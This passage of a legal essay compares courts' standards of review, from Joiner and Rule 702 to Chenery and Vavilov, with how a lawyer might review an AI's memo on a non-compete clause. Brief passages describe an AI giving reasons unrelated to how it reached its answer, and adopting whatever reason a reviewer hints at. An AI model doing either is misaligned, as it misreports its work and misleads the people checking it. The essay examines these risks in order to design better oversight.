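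Source checking would have exposed some of these problems. Anyone who opened the Italian paper could see that it stops short of the conclusion the experts used it to support. Source checking would not have exposed the problem with the mouse studies, because the experts could describe them accurately and still have no good reason to draw conclusions about a grown man whose hands were splashed with PCBs from newborn mice injected with them. When the defendants pointed this out, Joiner's side did not explain the step, but argued as though the dispute were about whether animal studies can ever support an expert's opinion.

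Justice Stevens, the only member of the Supreme Court not to join this part of the ruling, thought the trial judge had misunderstood how the experts reasoned. They had weighed all of the evidence together, as the Environmental Protection Agency does when it assesses cancer risks and as the defendants' own experts had done, and had never claimed that any one study was enough. The judge had taken the studies one at a time and found each insufficient. Stevens also noted that the experts had relied on work by at least thirteen researchers, but the judge's opinion discussed only six studies and the court record contained only one.

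Stevens was right that weak studies can add up. Suppose a scientist starts by giving the link between PCBs and lung cancer a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and then reads four independent studies. Each reports a result that is twice as likely if the link is real as if it is not. One study raises the chance only to 18%. All four together give odds of

(1/9) × 2⁴ = 16/9,

or a 64% chance. But a study belongs in the multiplication only if it bears on the question. If the Norwegian and Japanese studies are uninformative about PCBs, the remaining two bring the chance to just 31%. The figures are invented, but they show why a reviewer has to do both jobs. Going through the studies singly tells her which ones to count, and she then still has to ask what the survivors support in combination.

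*Joiner* also held that appellate courts should review such rulings for abuse of discretion, whether the trial judge admitted the expert or excluded him. Stevens stressed that the Court had not held that admitting Joiner's experts would have been wrong, so another judge could have admitted the same testimony and also been upheld.

Justice Breyer, who agreed with the majority, worried about asking judges to do this, since few of them have scientific training. He wrote that judges can get help by questioning the experts at a hearing before trial, hiring law clerks with technical training, or appointing an independent expert of their own. The New England Journal of Medicine had told the Court that scientific organisations could recommend suitable people.

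### The three parts of reliability

Federal courts now apply these ideas through a written rule. Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), a party who wants a qualified expert to testify must show that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- reliable principles and methods produced it; and
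- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

An expert can satisfy any one of the last three requirements and fail another. A doctor might use a well-tested method of diagnosis on too few test results, or have plenty of results and misapply the method. In the memo about Dana, stating a general rule after reading a single decision would fail the requirement for sufficient data. Using *Corbin*, which settled how long a clause may last, to decide how much territory it may cover would fail the requirement on application.

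The official notes printed with the rule in the U.S. Code quote an appellate decision under which *any* unreliable step makes the testimony inadmissible, whether the expert chose a bad method or misused a good one. However, the judge is not supposed to ask whether the final opinion is correct. Two experts can disagree completely and both be reliable enough to testify. The conclusion matters mainly as a warning sign. If an expert claims to have followed the standards of the profession but reaches a conclusion that other experts would not, the judge may suspect that he did not really follow them.

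Under the rule, experience can be enough to support an opinion, but the witness has to explain why it is enough and how it leads to the conclusion. The notes give the example of a police officer interpreting code words in a drug deal. His principle is that dealers regularly use code to hide what they are doing, and his method is to apply his long experience to the conversation.

The requirements of sufficient data and reliable application date from 2000, but many courts did not enforce them. Capra has been the reporter, or chief drafter, for the federal advisory committee on evidence since 1996. In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, Capra (2024) recounts that the committee learned of the problem from a law review article. Many judges were treating a thin factual basis or a misapplied method as a question of "weight", meaning something for the jury to consider after hearing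 the expert. The drafters had meant the two requirements as conditions for letting the jury hear the expert at all.

In effect, these judges were using a lower standard of proof. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that an expert had enough data, but can see how a reasonable jury might disagree. Many courts would have let the expert testify, although the standard the drafters intended would exclude him. Capra puts some of the blame on *Daubert*, which contains "language for everyone". Judges inclined to admit experts could quote its remark that cross-examination is the proper remedy for "shaky but admissible" evidence. The stricter standard appeared only in a footnote to the opinion and a brief remark in the long note of 2000, until it became part of the rule's text in December 2023.

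The 2023 amendment also changed the test from whether the expert had reliably applied the method to whether the expert's *opinion* reflects a reliable application. Capra wanted to stop experts from claiming more than their methods could support, especially forensic experts who compare evidence such as bullets and toolmarks. His survey of reported federal criminal cases had found such overstatement in about a quarter of them. The Department of Justice opposed an explicit ban, and other committee members feared endless arguments over whether a word like "definitely" went too far. Under the compromise wording, the judge must compare the strength of the conclusion with the strength of its basis.

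The drafters gave this job to judges because jurors may lack the knowledge to tell when an expert has gone too far. Breyer pointed out that judges may lack it too. But judges have time, written submissions and an opposing party with a strong motive to find the gap. The opposing party matters most for catching omissions. According to the committee's note, an expert with a sufficient basis may testify even if he has not read every study, and the other side can then confront him with what he missed. A company reading an AI's memo about Dana has no opponent to bring up *Pell* until someone sues.

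### Evidence from a machine, without an expert

Suppose the company sues Dana over lost sales and wants to use an AI system's estimate of the damage. If an economist relies on the estimate in her testimony, she has to satisfy Rule 702. It is much less clear what happens if an office assistant types in the question and reads out the answer. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces an abstract in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin says that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

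The advisory committee tried to close this gap with a new Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. The rule would apply the same four tests to machine-generated evidence that a party offered without an expert, if that evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments; LexBlog's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026) gives thermometers and scales as examples.

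The law firm Baker Botts counts more than seventy written comments on the draft. Many concerned the phrase "machine-generated", which the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, pointed out would literally cover any computer printout. Others objected to borrowing the tests. A submission in the hearing papers published by U.S. Courts (2026) argued that judges should not have to adapt vocabulary written for human witnesses to models and algorithms, and that the committee should write standards for machines directly.

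Judge Jesse Furman (2026), who chairs the committee, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that a few commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet. Many others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Commenters also disagreed about whether a court should ever admit such output without an expert to explain it, or whether good enough test results could take the expert's place.

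The committee redrafted the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" and to require advance notice to the other side. The new version ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but a judge may accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Under the draft note, if nobody can explain how a system works, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this if an expert shows how developers trained the system and if evidence such as validation studies establishes a low error rate.

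That exception lets judges accept a record of correct outcomes in place of an explanation of the reasoning. This is sensible for a system that has been tested on thousands of similar questions with known answers, and the note tells judges to check that the tests resembled the case at hand. It would help much less with the estimate of Dana's lost sales, because nobody can observe what the company would have sold if she had stayed. Even if a system's average error rate is low, its answer in a particular case may be wrong. A lawyer can question a human expert about that possibility in cross-examination, but the committee was concerned that lawyers cannot do the same with an AI system. Its draft note suggests that judges consider warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it.

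On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule for now, and it reported this to its parent committee in early June. Overley's *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (2026) reports that members also wanted time to digest a survey of nearly a thousand judges. They scheduled a mini-conference with technical experts and practising lawyers for 15 October 2026, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Even after the conference, the revised text would need another round of public comment, as the committee had agreed, and then consideration by several more bodies, ending with the Supreme Court and Congress. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid worries about the burden on litigators and disagreement over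 how to define AI. For now, judges have to handle cases like the office assistant and the printout under the existing rules.

### Whether judges should study the science

In government agencies, the experts make the decision themselves. Judges have disagreed for half a century about how closely to examine the technical part of such decisions. The classic exchange comes from *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). The EPA had ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages, which the law allowed if emissions from an additive "will endanger" public health. People also absorb lead from food, water and old paint, so no study could neatly isolate the harm done by cars. A three-judge panel of the federal appellate court in Washington struck down the order because it decided that the agency had misjudged the scientific evidence. The full court reheard the case and upheld the order five to four.

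Judge Wright's majority opinion reviewed the studies at length. He reasoned that the agency did not need a single decisive study, because several suggestive results could together support its conclusion even if each was inconclusive. Justice Stevens later defended the same kind of reasoning in *Joiner*.

Chief Judge Bazelon voted with the majority but disagreed with his colleagues about what judges should review. He called it "dangerously unreliable" for judges without technical training to review scientific evidence, and he took the original panel's decision as proof. He warned that judges who weigh such data themselves will produce plausible but simplistic arguments for whichever side they favour. He wanted courts to focus on the agency's procedures. If the agency had to disclose its evidence, answer criticism and explain itself in public, other scientists could find the mistakes that judges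 would miss.

Judge Leventhal, also in the majority, answered that the court could not give up on reviewing the substance, though that would be easier. Congress gives agencies broad powers on the understanding that courts will check whether they use them reasonably, and a judge cannot tell whether a decision is reasonable without understanding it. He expected judges to learn as much of the science as a case required, as they already did in patent disputes, but he did not want them to choose the best policy. He thought it better to have no judicial review at all than a pretence of it, which would lend a court's approval to a decision the court had not understood.

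Bazelon's approach depends on somebody outside the court doing the technical checking. Refiners, doctors and environmental groups were there to do it for lead in petrol, but most decisions attract less attention. An agency can also publish everything, reply to every comment and still draw a conclusion its data do not support. Judges who follow Leventhal's approach can catch that kind of error, but they sometimes see one where there is none. The judges in *Ethyl* all had the same record, and nearly half would have thrown out the order.

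The U.S. Supreme Court soon ruled out much of what Bazelon wanted. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), a case about nuclear power, it held that courts generally may not make agencies follow procedures beyond those the law already requires. Two decisions in 1983 then set the limits of substantive review. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric*, the Court said that judges must defer most when an agency makes scientific predictions at the edge of what is known. In *State Farm*, it required agencies to examine the relevant data and state a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". The road safety agency in that case had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts because carmakers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach. The agency lost because it had never considered requiring airbags instead. The judges needed very little engineering knowledge to notice this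 omission, since the agency's own earlier work had treated airbags as effective.

### The reasons the agency gave

Courts can review an agency's reasoning only if they know which reasoning to review. Under the *Chenery* rule, they assess an agency's discretionary decision only on the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision, although they can uphold a trial judge's judgment on other grounds.

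The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). While a utility company was reorganising under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, its managers bought some of its preferred shares. The commission did not accuse them of fraud, but it refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company as other holders could. It said courts had long forbidden people in a position of trust to trade in this way. The Supreme Court found that courts had established no such principle. The commission's lawyers also defended the decision by citing its experience with reorganisations. That defence might have been good enough, but the Court refused to consider it because the commission had not relied on it in its decision, and sent the case back.

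The commission then reached the same result for the reason its lawyers had suggested, and the Court upheld it in 1947. Justice Jackson dissented, objecting that the Court was deferring to administrative experience when no law supported the order. Sending the case back added four years, but it left the choice with the commission, where Congress had placed it. If the Court had supplied the missing argument, it would have been making that choice itself. It would also have been guessing at the result, because an agency that learns its first reason is bad may decide differently when it reconsiders.

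*Chenery* keeps lawyers from inventing a justification afterwards, but it does not guarantee that the agency's original explanation was sincere. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the government said it was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights law. Internal documents showed that the commerce secretary had wanted the question from the start and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court rejected the stated reason as contrived. The Court might have accepted it if the challengers had not obtained emails and testimony from outside the official file, which courts seldom let anyone demand.

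### Reviewing the reasoning and the outcome together

Canada's Supreme Court combined several of these ideas in *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to a couple living under false names. He learned that they were Russian spies when American police arrested them in 2010. Almost everyone born in Canada is a citizen, but the law makes an exception for the children of a diplomat "or other representative or employee in Canada of a foreign government". The official in charge of citizenship records decided that the exception covered spies and cancelled his certificate. She relied on a junior analyst's report for her reasons.

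Canadian courts normally ask whether an administrative decision was reasonable. Under this deferential standard, judges do not first work out their own answer and compare the decision with it. Before *Vavilov*, courts had sometimes upheld a poorly explained decision because good reasons for it could have been given, but the majority in *Vavilov* rejected that practice. Where the law requires reasons, the official must actually have justified the outcome, and a court may not replace a flawed explanation with its own.

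A decision can fail this review in two ways. Its reasoning may be incoherent, for example because it is circular or starts from an absurd premise. Or the reasoning may be coherent but the decision untenable given the facts, the governing law or the parties' arguments. Judges should be able to follow the official's reasoning from beginning to end without finding a fatal flaw, but they should not conduct a "line-by-line treasure hunt for error". A flaw has to be central enough to make the whole decision unreasonable. Judges should also remember that a specialist's knowledge may explain a result that puzzles an outsider, and they should expect fuller reasons when a decision has severe consequences for someone.

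The analyst's report failed because it left out arguments against its conclusion. Another part of the same section suggested that the exception covered only people with diplomatic immunity, which Vavilov's parents never had. International law and earlier court decisions supported that reading. Vavilov had raised many of these points in his written submissions, and the report did not address them. A reader who saw only the report could have found its argument plausible, but the judges also had his submissions and could see what was missing.

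A court that finds a decision unreasonable normally sends it back to the official to decide again, as in *Chenery*. The Canadian judges made an exception for cases in which only one answer is possible. They thought Vavilov's case was one of these, so he kept his citizenship.

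## Applying the courts' division of review to AI work

Several lawyers have proposed applying the courts' standards of review to AI work. They would put the AI in the trial judge's place and a person in the appellate court's, but they disagree about how much the person should defer to the AI.

*How AI can learn from the law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) is mainly about medicine. In many current systems, a person validates every output before anyone acts on it. The paper proposes letting the AI decide first and involving an expert only if someone affected, such as a patient, relative, doctor or insurer, appeals. This would save experts' time and keep their inconsistencies out of routine decisions. Appeals would also let experts consider facts too rare for a statistical model to include. For example, an algorithm that ranks patients for kidney transplants may sensibly count the distance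 between donor and recipient, but Hawaii is so far from the mainland that a reviewer might make an exception for someone there.

How closely the reviewer checked the AI's work would depend on which of them was better at answering the question. If the only issue is accuracy, such as whether a spot on an X-ray needs a second look, the AI may be better, and she would overrule it only for clear error. If the issue is whether the model is unfair or misspecified (designed to predict the wrong thing), she could review the whole model de novo. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a hospital algorithm that used patients' costs as a stand-in for how much care they needed. Black patients in the data tended to cost less to treat, so the algorithm recommended fewer resources for them at the same level of need. It could have done this even if it predicted costs perfectly, so a reviewer who checked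 only the accuracy of its predictions would have missed the mistake. The mistake resembles the choice of a wrong legal test in *Lakeridge*.

Judge Schlegel, in *Rethinking Appellate Review in the Age of AI-Assisted Judicial Decisions*, considers having appellate courts review de novo every part of a ruling that a trial judge reached with an AI's help, including findings of fact, damages and decisions about evidence. Schlegel questions why courts would ever defer to an AI. A human judge can explain how she weighed the evidence, Schlegel argues, but nobody can look inside an AI to see how it did so, and an appellate court usually cannot inspect the training data for bias. Leis (2023), in *Judicial Review of Commissioner HAL 9000*, sees the same obstacle for courts reviewing government agencies that let an AI find the facts.

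One answer, from Cohen and colleagues, is that the bot may be more accurate. Schlegel's proposal also covers rulings in which a human judge did much of the work. If a judge had an AI summarise the exhibits but herself watched Bartlett hesitate on the witness stand, there is as much reason as before to trust her on credibility. An appellate court that decided the point afresh from a transcript would lose her advantage and learn nothing more about the AI. Schlegel acknowledges a different drawback, the extra work for appellate courts.

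In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes that judges review how an agency tested its AI instead of examining the AI's reasoning. The agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" that records what the system is for, what data it uses, how well it performs, how testers tried to make it fail, who is responsible for it and how it has changed. If independent auditors confirmed that the agency met the required standards, courts would presume that the technical part of its decision was reasonable. Caputo calls this "deference to audit". A person who lost a benefit could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests had missed, but not by objecting to AI in general.

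Caputo prefers this to demanding an explanation of each decision, because an agency could supply a plausible one that had nothing to do with how the AI reached its answer. But an audit mostly measures a system's average performance. Finding that a system decides 97% of disability claims correctly does not help a claimant among the other 3% unless she can find the flaw herself. Judges also cannot tell a good audit from a bad one without help. Caputo would rely on auditors inside the agency, government auditors outside it, and a central office for the systems with the greatest impact.

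### Law and fact are not reasoning and sources

The courts' distinction between law and fact does not match the distinction between an AI's reasoning and its sources, as some claims about Dana's case show. The courts' standards are therefore not advice to examine an AI's reasoning closely and take its facts on trust.

| | Claim about a source | Inference step |
|---|---|---|
| Law: the court decides afresh | *Harlan* requires a reasonable territory | That requirement also covers sales managers |
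| Fact: the court defers | Dana's invoices come from three counties | Dana could use the price list to help a competitor |

Appellate courts defer to trial courts on much of their reasoning, such as the Tax Court's inference in *Duberstein* about why a businessman had received a Cadillac. They also decide afresh some questions that look like source checking. For example, an appellate judge reads *Harlan* for herself, whatever the trial judge wrote about it.

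However, she does much more than check sources. She wants to know what the law requires, so she also looks for decisions that limit *Harlan* or add to it, and she has a reasonable chance of finding *Pell*, the case the AI missed. De novo review of the law takes a lot of work because the reviewer repeats much of the research, but repeating it is also how she finds missing cases.

### Dana's memo on appeal

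Suppose the company's lawyer reviews the memo the way an appellate court reviews a judgment under *Lakeridge*. She starts with the legal test and the precedents (claims 1 and 2) and decides for herself what they require.

The lawyer then turns to the facts. A court would defer to findings about where Dana sold or whether she used the price list, but it would generally read the contract for itself, because the meaning of plain contract wording counts as a question of law. Clear-error review would not reveal that the memo leaves out the date Dana signed, because that review only checks whether the findings in the memo are mistaken. The lawyer will look for the date only if she already knows about *Pell*, so she has to settle the law before she can tell which facts are missing.

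The remaining claims are mostly mixed questions. Courts could develop a rule about territory, perhaps that a ban may cover only the area where the employee met customers, and under *Lakeridge* that points to de novo review. Whether Dana's job resembles the one in *Corbin* depends on details that are unlikely to recur in other cases, which points to deference.

This works less well for a company than for a court. An appellate court's opinions guide other judges, so it can save its effort for questions that recur. The company wants the right answer about Dana, and a mistake on a question that will never come up again can harm it just as much. Before the lawyer defers to the AI on the comparison with *Corbin*, she needs a reason to think that the AI is better placed to make it. There is no obvious reason, since the AI has read a job description, while Dana's supervisor has watched her work.

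| Part of the memo | How a court would probably review it | What suits the company's lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| What the cases require | De novo | De novo, with her own search for missing cases |
| What the contract provides | De novo if the wording is plain | Read it, since it is short |
| Where Dana sold | Clear error | Sample the records if there are many |
| Whether the territory is reasonable | De novo | De novo |
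| Whether her job resembles the one in *Corbin* | Clear error | Ask someone who knows the job |

Claim 10 ends with a prediction that a court would "probably" enforce the clause. The courts' scheme does not cover such predictions, because a trial judge rules on whether a clause is enforceable and does not forecast what another judge will do. A reviewer can check these forecasts by recording many of them and counting how often the ones marked "probably" came true.

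### A right answer for a wrong reason

One version of the memo reaches the right answer from the false premise that signed contracts always bind. An appellate court could still affirm a trial judge who had ruled that way, but under *Chenery* it could not uphold an agency's discretionary decision that rested on a similar error.

For a single AI answer, the rule for trial judges fits better. *Chenery* protects a choice that Congress gave to an agency, and nobody has given the AI a choice that the lawyer must respect. If she can see that the clause meets every legal condition, she gains little by having the AI rewrite the memo. But she has to find the better ground, check it against the contract and the cases, and put it in the memo in place of the bad one, because a feeling that the conclusion sounds right does not count as a ground.

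If the company will use the AI again, sending the work back makes more sense. Suppose the argument that signed contracts always bind gives the right answer for nine employees in ten. It does no harm in Dana's case, but across 200 employees it produces about twenty wrong answers. Sending the work back added four years to the dispute in *Chenery*, but an AI can rewrite a memo in minutes. That speed creates a risk, because the AI may keep its old conclusion and attach whatever reason the reviewer hinted at. The reviewer will learn more by changing the facts. If the AI also approves a clause that covers the whole country, it is probably still relying on the bad argument.

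Even then, her confidence should last only as long as the model stays the same. Caputo would require agencies to give notice of any update that significantly changes a system's results or reasoning. An update could leave the share of successful disability claims unchanged but shift the emphasis from work history to medical evidence, so claimants would need to argue their cases differently.

Approving a memo under light review can also cause a problem later, if someone treats the approval as though the review had been thorough. *Deference Mistakes* (Masur and Ouellette, 2015) collects rulings in which courts made this mistake with precedents. In one example, a federal appellate court reviewing a state conviction under a very deferential standard declined to speculate about whether the Constitution entitled a defendant to use a witness's psychiatric records. A trial judge later cited the decision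 as *holding* that denying a defendant such records did not violate the Constitution.

These mistakes may not cancel out, because appeals are often one-sided. Defendants bring almost all criminal appeals, and they are more likely to challenge evidence the judge admitted than evidence the judge excluded. Appellate courts therefore issue many deferential rulings that uphold the admission of evidence. Judges who misread those rulings as endorsements will gradually admit more evidence. Masur and Ouellette document individual mistakes but do not claim to prove that those mistakes changed the law.

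A company that stores approved memos for its AI to consult could make the same mistake. If the lawyer approved Dana's memo because nothing in it looked clearly mistaken, the AI might later rely on it as authority that a three-county ban is reasonable. Masur and Ouellette consider having appellate courts state that they might have decided a question differently if they had considered it afresh. The lawyer could similarly write on the memo that she checked the citations but did not review the ban's territory.

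### Where the comparison strains

Appeals courts defer to trial judges in large part because the judges saw and heard the witnesses. That reason doesn't apply to an AI that works from a contract and published cases, because its reviewer can read the same documents. The best argument for deferring to the AI anyway is the one the Supreme Court gave in *Anderson*, that repeating the work would take great effort and add little accuracy. If the AI has read 40,000 invoices to find out where Dana sold, the lawyer could read them all too, but she would tire and probably make more mistakes. She would do better to check a few hundred at random. This argument supports deference only when the record is long and the AI has proved accurate at reading such records.

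The reviewer often has the better record. Cohen and colleagues mention the "broken-leg cue", from an example by the psychologist Paul Meehl. A statistical model predicts that a professor will go to the movies, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg can make a better prediction. Similarly, Dana's supervisor might know that she never opened the price list.

Appellate courts also hear from a losing party who has searched the decision for mistakes. A company has no such party when a memo supports the conclusion it hoped for. This is also a problem for Cohen and colleagues, whose design depends on appeals. A patient whom an algorithm ranks low for a kidney has reason to complain, but one whose X-ray the AI wrongly clears does not know about the error. Yet checking X-rays is their own example of a task for clear-error review. They suggest free "appeal assistants" for poorer patients who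 may not appeal, but an assistant cannot help someone who never learns of the error.

Reviewers can get around this by choosing some cases themselves. *Reviewing Administrative Review*, a study of millions of Social Security disability cases, found that outcomes depended more on which judge heard a claim than on how strong the claim was. It suggests selecting cases for review at random where claimants rarely appeal. A company can also ask a colleague, or a second AI, to play the losing party and argue Dana's side. Someone looking for a way out of the clause would be much more likely to find *Pell* than someone checking the memo line by line. The stand-in would still not know everything Dana knows, including that she never got a raise for signing.

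The volume of AI work is a harder problem, because courts seem to review less strictly when they are busy, even if the standard stays the same. Huang's *Lightened Scrutiny* (2011) studied two federal appellate courts that received a flood of immigration appeals. According to Masur and Ouellette's summary, those courts began to overturn trial judges in other civil cases less often than other appellate courts did. A lawyer with fifty AI memos to approve by Friday will probably review them less strictly too.

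High volume has the advantage of revealing patterns. In *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, Gelbach and Marcus (2018) defend court review of agencies that decide huge numbers of disability and immigration cases. They argue that seeing so many cases lets judges identify recurring problems in an agency's work and also correct individual decisions. Cohen and colleagues would pool appeals for this reason. The bias in the hospital algorithm would have been hard to see in any one patient's case.

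Finding a common fault does not take a large sample. If a fault affects 3% of an AI's memos, the chance that a random hundred will include at least one of them is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

This holds whether the AI wrote ten thousand memos or ten million, although the reviewer still has to recognise the fault when she sees it. But the sample protects only later users. If the faulty memo about Dana was not among the hundred, the company has already acted on it. Caputo also accepts that deference to audits works only if the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems. Otherwise, the proposal fails and the dossier only adds paperwork.

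### Whether the standard changes the result

The choice between these proposals matters little if reviewers behave the same way under every standard. Verkuil (2002), in *An Outcomes Analysis of Scope of Review Standards*, asked whether the strictness of the standard predicts how often courts overturn administrative decisions. Sometimes it did, but in two areas with many cases the results were the opposite of what the standards would predict.

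The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets people request government documents. Judges are supposed to decide de novo whether an agency may withhold them, but the government wins 90% of the time, according to a draft recommendation from the National Archives (2026) that attributes the figure to Verkuil. Review of Social Security disability decisions is deferential, yet district courts reverse them or send them back more than half the time. Adelman, a federal judge, noted this in *Decision and Order*, citing Verkuil and Lubbers (2002), *Alternative Approaches to Judicial Review of Social Security Disability Cases*.

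This may be partly because a reversal rate depends on the quality of the decisions as well as the strictness of the review. Even lenient judges will overturn many decisions if most are bad. Judges in FOIA cases also don't seem to really decide afresh. Another draft from the National Archives quotes the view that courts find ways to defer to agencies without formally giving up de novo review, for example by relying on the agencies' sworn statements.

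Zaring (2010), in *Reasonable Agencies*, examined six doctrines that courts use to review agencies. In 226 new cases, courts upheld about 70% of agency actions under each of two standards for reviewing facts. When he combined these with more than a dozen earlier studies, for a total of 5,081 cases, the rate was about 70% whichever doctrine the court applied. He concluded that courts should replace all six with the single question of whether the agency acted reasonably. Pierce, in *What Do the Studies of Judicial Review of Agency Actions Mean?*, reviewed ten such studies and found a similar rate, about two-thirds, under every doctrine.

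Pierce nonetheless thought Zaring's single question was incomplete. In a review for the online journal Jotwell, he wrote that judges need criteria for what is reasonable, and that the six doctrines already supply three: how the decision fits the statute, how it fits the evidence, and the quality of the reasoning that connects it to both. This list is a better guide for someone reviewing an AI's memo than the distinction between law and fact, because it covers both the sources and the reasoning from them. Another law professor, Kathryn Watts, worried in Jotwell that a single standard would ignore the different strengths of courts and agencies.

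Standards of review can matter even when appeals succeed at similar rates under each, because parties choose which cases to appeal. Suppose judges make 1,000 rulings, of which an appellate court would overturn 300 under a strict standard and 100 under a lenient one. Losing parties who know the standard will not bring hopeless appeals, and winners will settle the cases they would clearly lose on appeal. If the court decides only the fifty closest cases on each side of the line between reversing and affirming, it reverses half of them under either standard, even though 200 more of the original rulings would be overturned under the strict one if appealed. The economists George Priest and Benjamin Klein made the general version of this argument in 1984.

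Masur and Ouellette, who think standards do matter, point out that selection of this kind should hide their effect, so they find it significant that several studies detected one anyway. Illinois appellate courts affirmed less often under less deferential standards, and a study of federal appellate courts found that deference considerably reduced the chance of outright reversal. The best evidence they cite comes from criminal sentencing. Every convicted offender must get a sentence, so nobody can select which cases count, and trial judges clearly changed how they sentenced when the standard for reviewing sentences changed. Appellate courts can thus influence trial judges without reversing them. In 2013, federal appellate courts reversed only 6.8% of the cases they decided on the merits.

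*Deference Realities* (Stiglitz, 2026) has by far the most data. Stiglitz searched about 500,000 published federal decisions going back to 1875 for disputes over an agency's interpretation of a statute, using language models that he trained on examples and checked against experts' readings. He then compared how often agencies won as the courts became more deferential, first after 1937 and again after 1984, when the Supreme Court's *Chevron* decision required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. He compared the same judges before and after each change, and tried windows from five to forty years. He found no consistent link between how deferential the courts were and how often agencies won.

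Agencies may have responded to *Chevron* by adopting bolder readings of statutes, which would hide part of its effect. Stiglitz's model suggests that some of the effect would still show, because agencies also like to win. Selection is probably a smaller problem here than in private disputes, since someone challenges most important regulations. An internal audit at the Environmental Protection Agency found that opponents had taken 80% of its rules to court.

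Stiglitz suspects that judges' limited time matters more than the doctrine. They cannot decide most cases afresh, so they tend to defer whatever the standard of review, and when they care about a case they can usually reach the result they want. Justice Blackmun wrote "Whew!" on the first page of the draft opinion in *Chevron*, perhaps because he no longer had to think about a complicated question.

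On this evidence, telling lawyers to review AI memos de novo will probably change little unless the company also gives them the hours to do it. *Changing Standards of Review* (Dobbins, 2019) observes that the ideal experiment would have courts review the same cases under different standards, which is impossible in practice. A company, however, can easily test its instruction by giving the same memo, with known errors, to two groups of lawyers and telling only one group to defer.

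### What the analogy assumes

Dividing review the way courts do assumes that the reviewer can separate the parts. This can be hard when, as in Claim 9, one sentence combines a fact about where Dana worked with a judgment about what is reasonable. The company could ask the AI to list its facts, its rules and its applications of those rules separately, much as Rule 52 requires trial judges to state facts and law separately. The list would make the memo easier to check, but the AI's view of the law would still have determined which facts it listed.

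The analogy also assumes that the reviewer is better than the AI at the questions she keeps for herself. Oldfather (2012) notes that textbooks disagree about why appellate courts review law de novo. Some credit appellate judges with greater competence, while others cite the need for uniform rules. Even if a company's lawyer knows no more law than the AI, the company can still benefit from having her decide legal questions, because all its offices will follow one reading of *Harlan*. But if she keeps a question because she is supposed to be more accurate, someone should check whether she is more accurate than the AI.

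In one version of automated umpiring tried by baseball's top minor league, the roles are reversed. A human makes the call, and the teams can appeal a limited number of calls to the machine. *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* (Hasday, 2025) reports that human umpires get about 8% of ball and strike calls wrong, and that even critics of the automated system accept that it is more accurate. Legal questions, unlike ball and strike calls, can't be settled with radar. Hasday suggests ranking AI and human judges by how well their decisions match those of human appellate judges, but this treats the appellate judges as correct, so it could never show that an AI was better than they are.

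Finally, the analogy assumes that the memo gives the AI's real reasons. Schlegel assumes that human judges can explain how they reached a decision. Caputo doubts that people can do this reliably, and warns that an AI may likewise cite factors that played no part in its answer. This may not matter much for a single memo. If the cases are real, the facts are right, nothing is missing and each step follows, the company can rely on the argument however the AI came to write it. But it matters a great deal for the next memo, because the lawyer may have approved reasoning that the AI never used. The AI might have reached its answer on the ground that signed contracts always bind, and only afterward written a careful paragraph about three counties.

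## Audits of AI citations and court cases over false ones

To check the citation to *Corbin* in Dana's memo, a lawyer has to find the case, match its details against the citation, compare any quotation with the text, and judge whether the case supports the claim. The steps get progressively harder, and many checkers, human and automated, stop before the last one.

A citation to an American case gives the parties' names, the court, the year, the volume and page where the case begins in a reporter (a series of printed decisions), and often the exact page that supports the claim. Any of these can be wrong while the rest are right. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* gives an example from an immigration case in Michigan. Government lawyers cited *Taylor v. Hott*, with a volume and page, for the claim that trial judges cannot review an immigration judge's refusal to grant bond. The judge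 looked up the reference and found a real decision with a different name, about commercial arbitration. The judge could not find a *Taylor v. Hott* from the appellate court the lawyers had named, or any federal case with the words they had quoted. A checker who confirmed only that the volume and page led to a real decision would have passed the citation.

Deciding whether a case supports a claim takes legal judgment, unlike comparing a quotation with the original, which is only tedious. In the test by Demir and Canbaz, language models read a New York decision and say whether it supports a short description of it. One decision upheld a conviction under section 600(2)(a) of the state's Vehicle and Traffic Law, and the description said the case involved leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was hurt. The section forbids exactly that, but the decision never states it. Demir and Canbaz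 therefore count the description as unsupported, and most of their seven models got it wrong by accepting it. Many lawyers would accept it too, since they read decisions with the statute in mind.

The same problem comes up with *Corbin*, which found twelve months reasonable for a sales manager who knew her employer's prices. If a memo cites it for the claim that twelve months is reasonable for managers with confidential knowledge, the checker has to decide how broadly the ruling applies. That is an inference about the case, and careful lawyers could disagree on it. In Verma's *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), three legal analysts judged the same twenty citations, ten from court opinions and ten from lawyers' briefs. All three agreed on nine of the citations from opinions and eight of those from briefs.

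### What automated checkers catch

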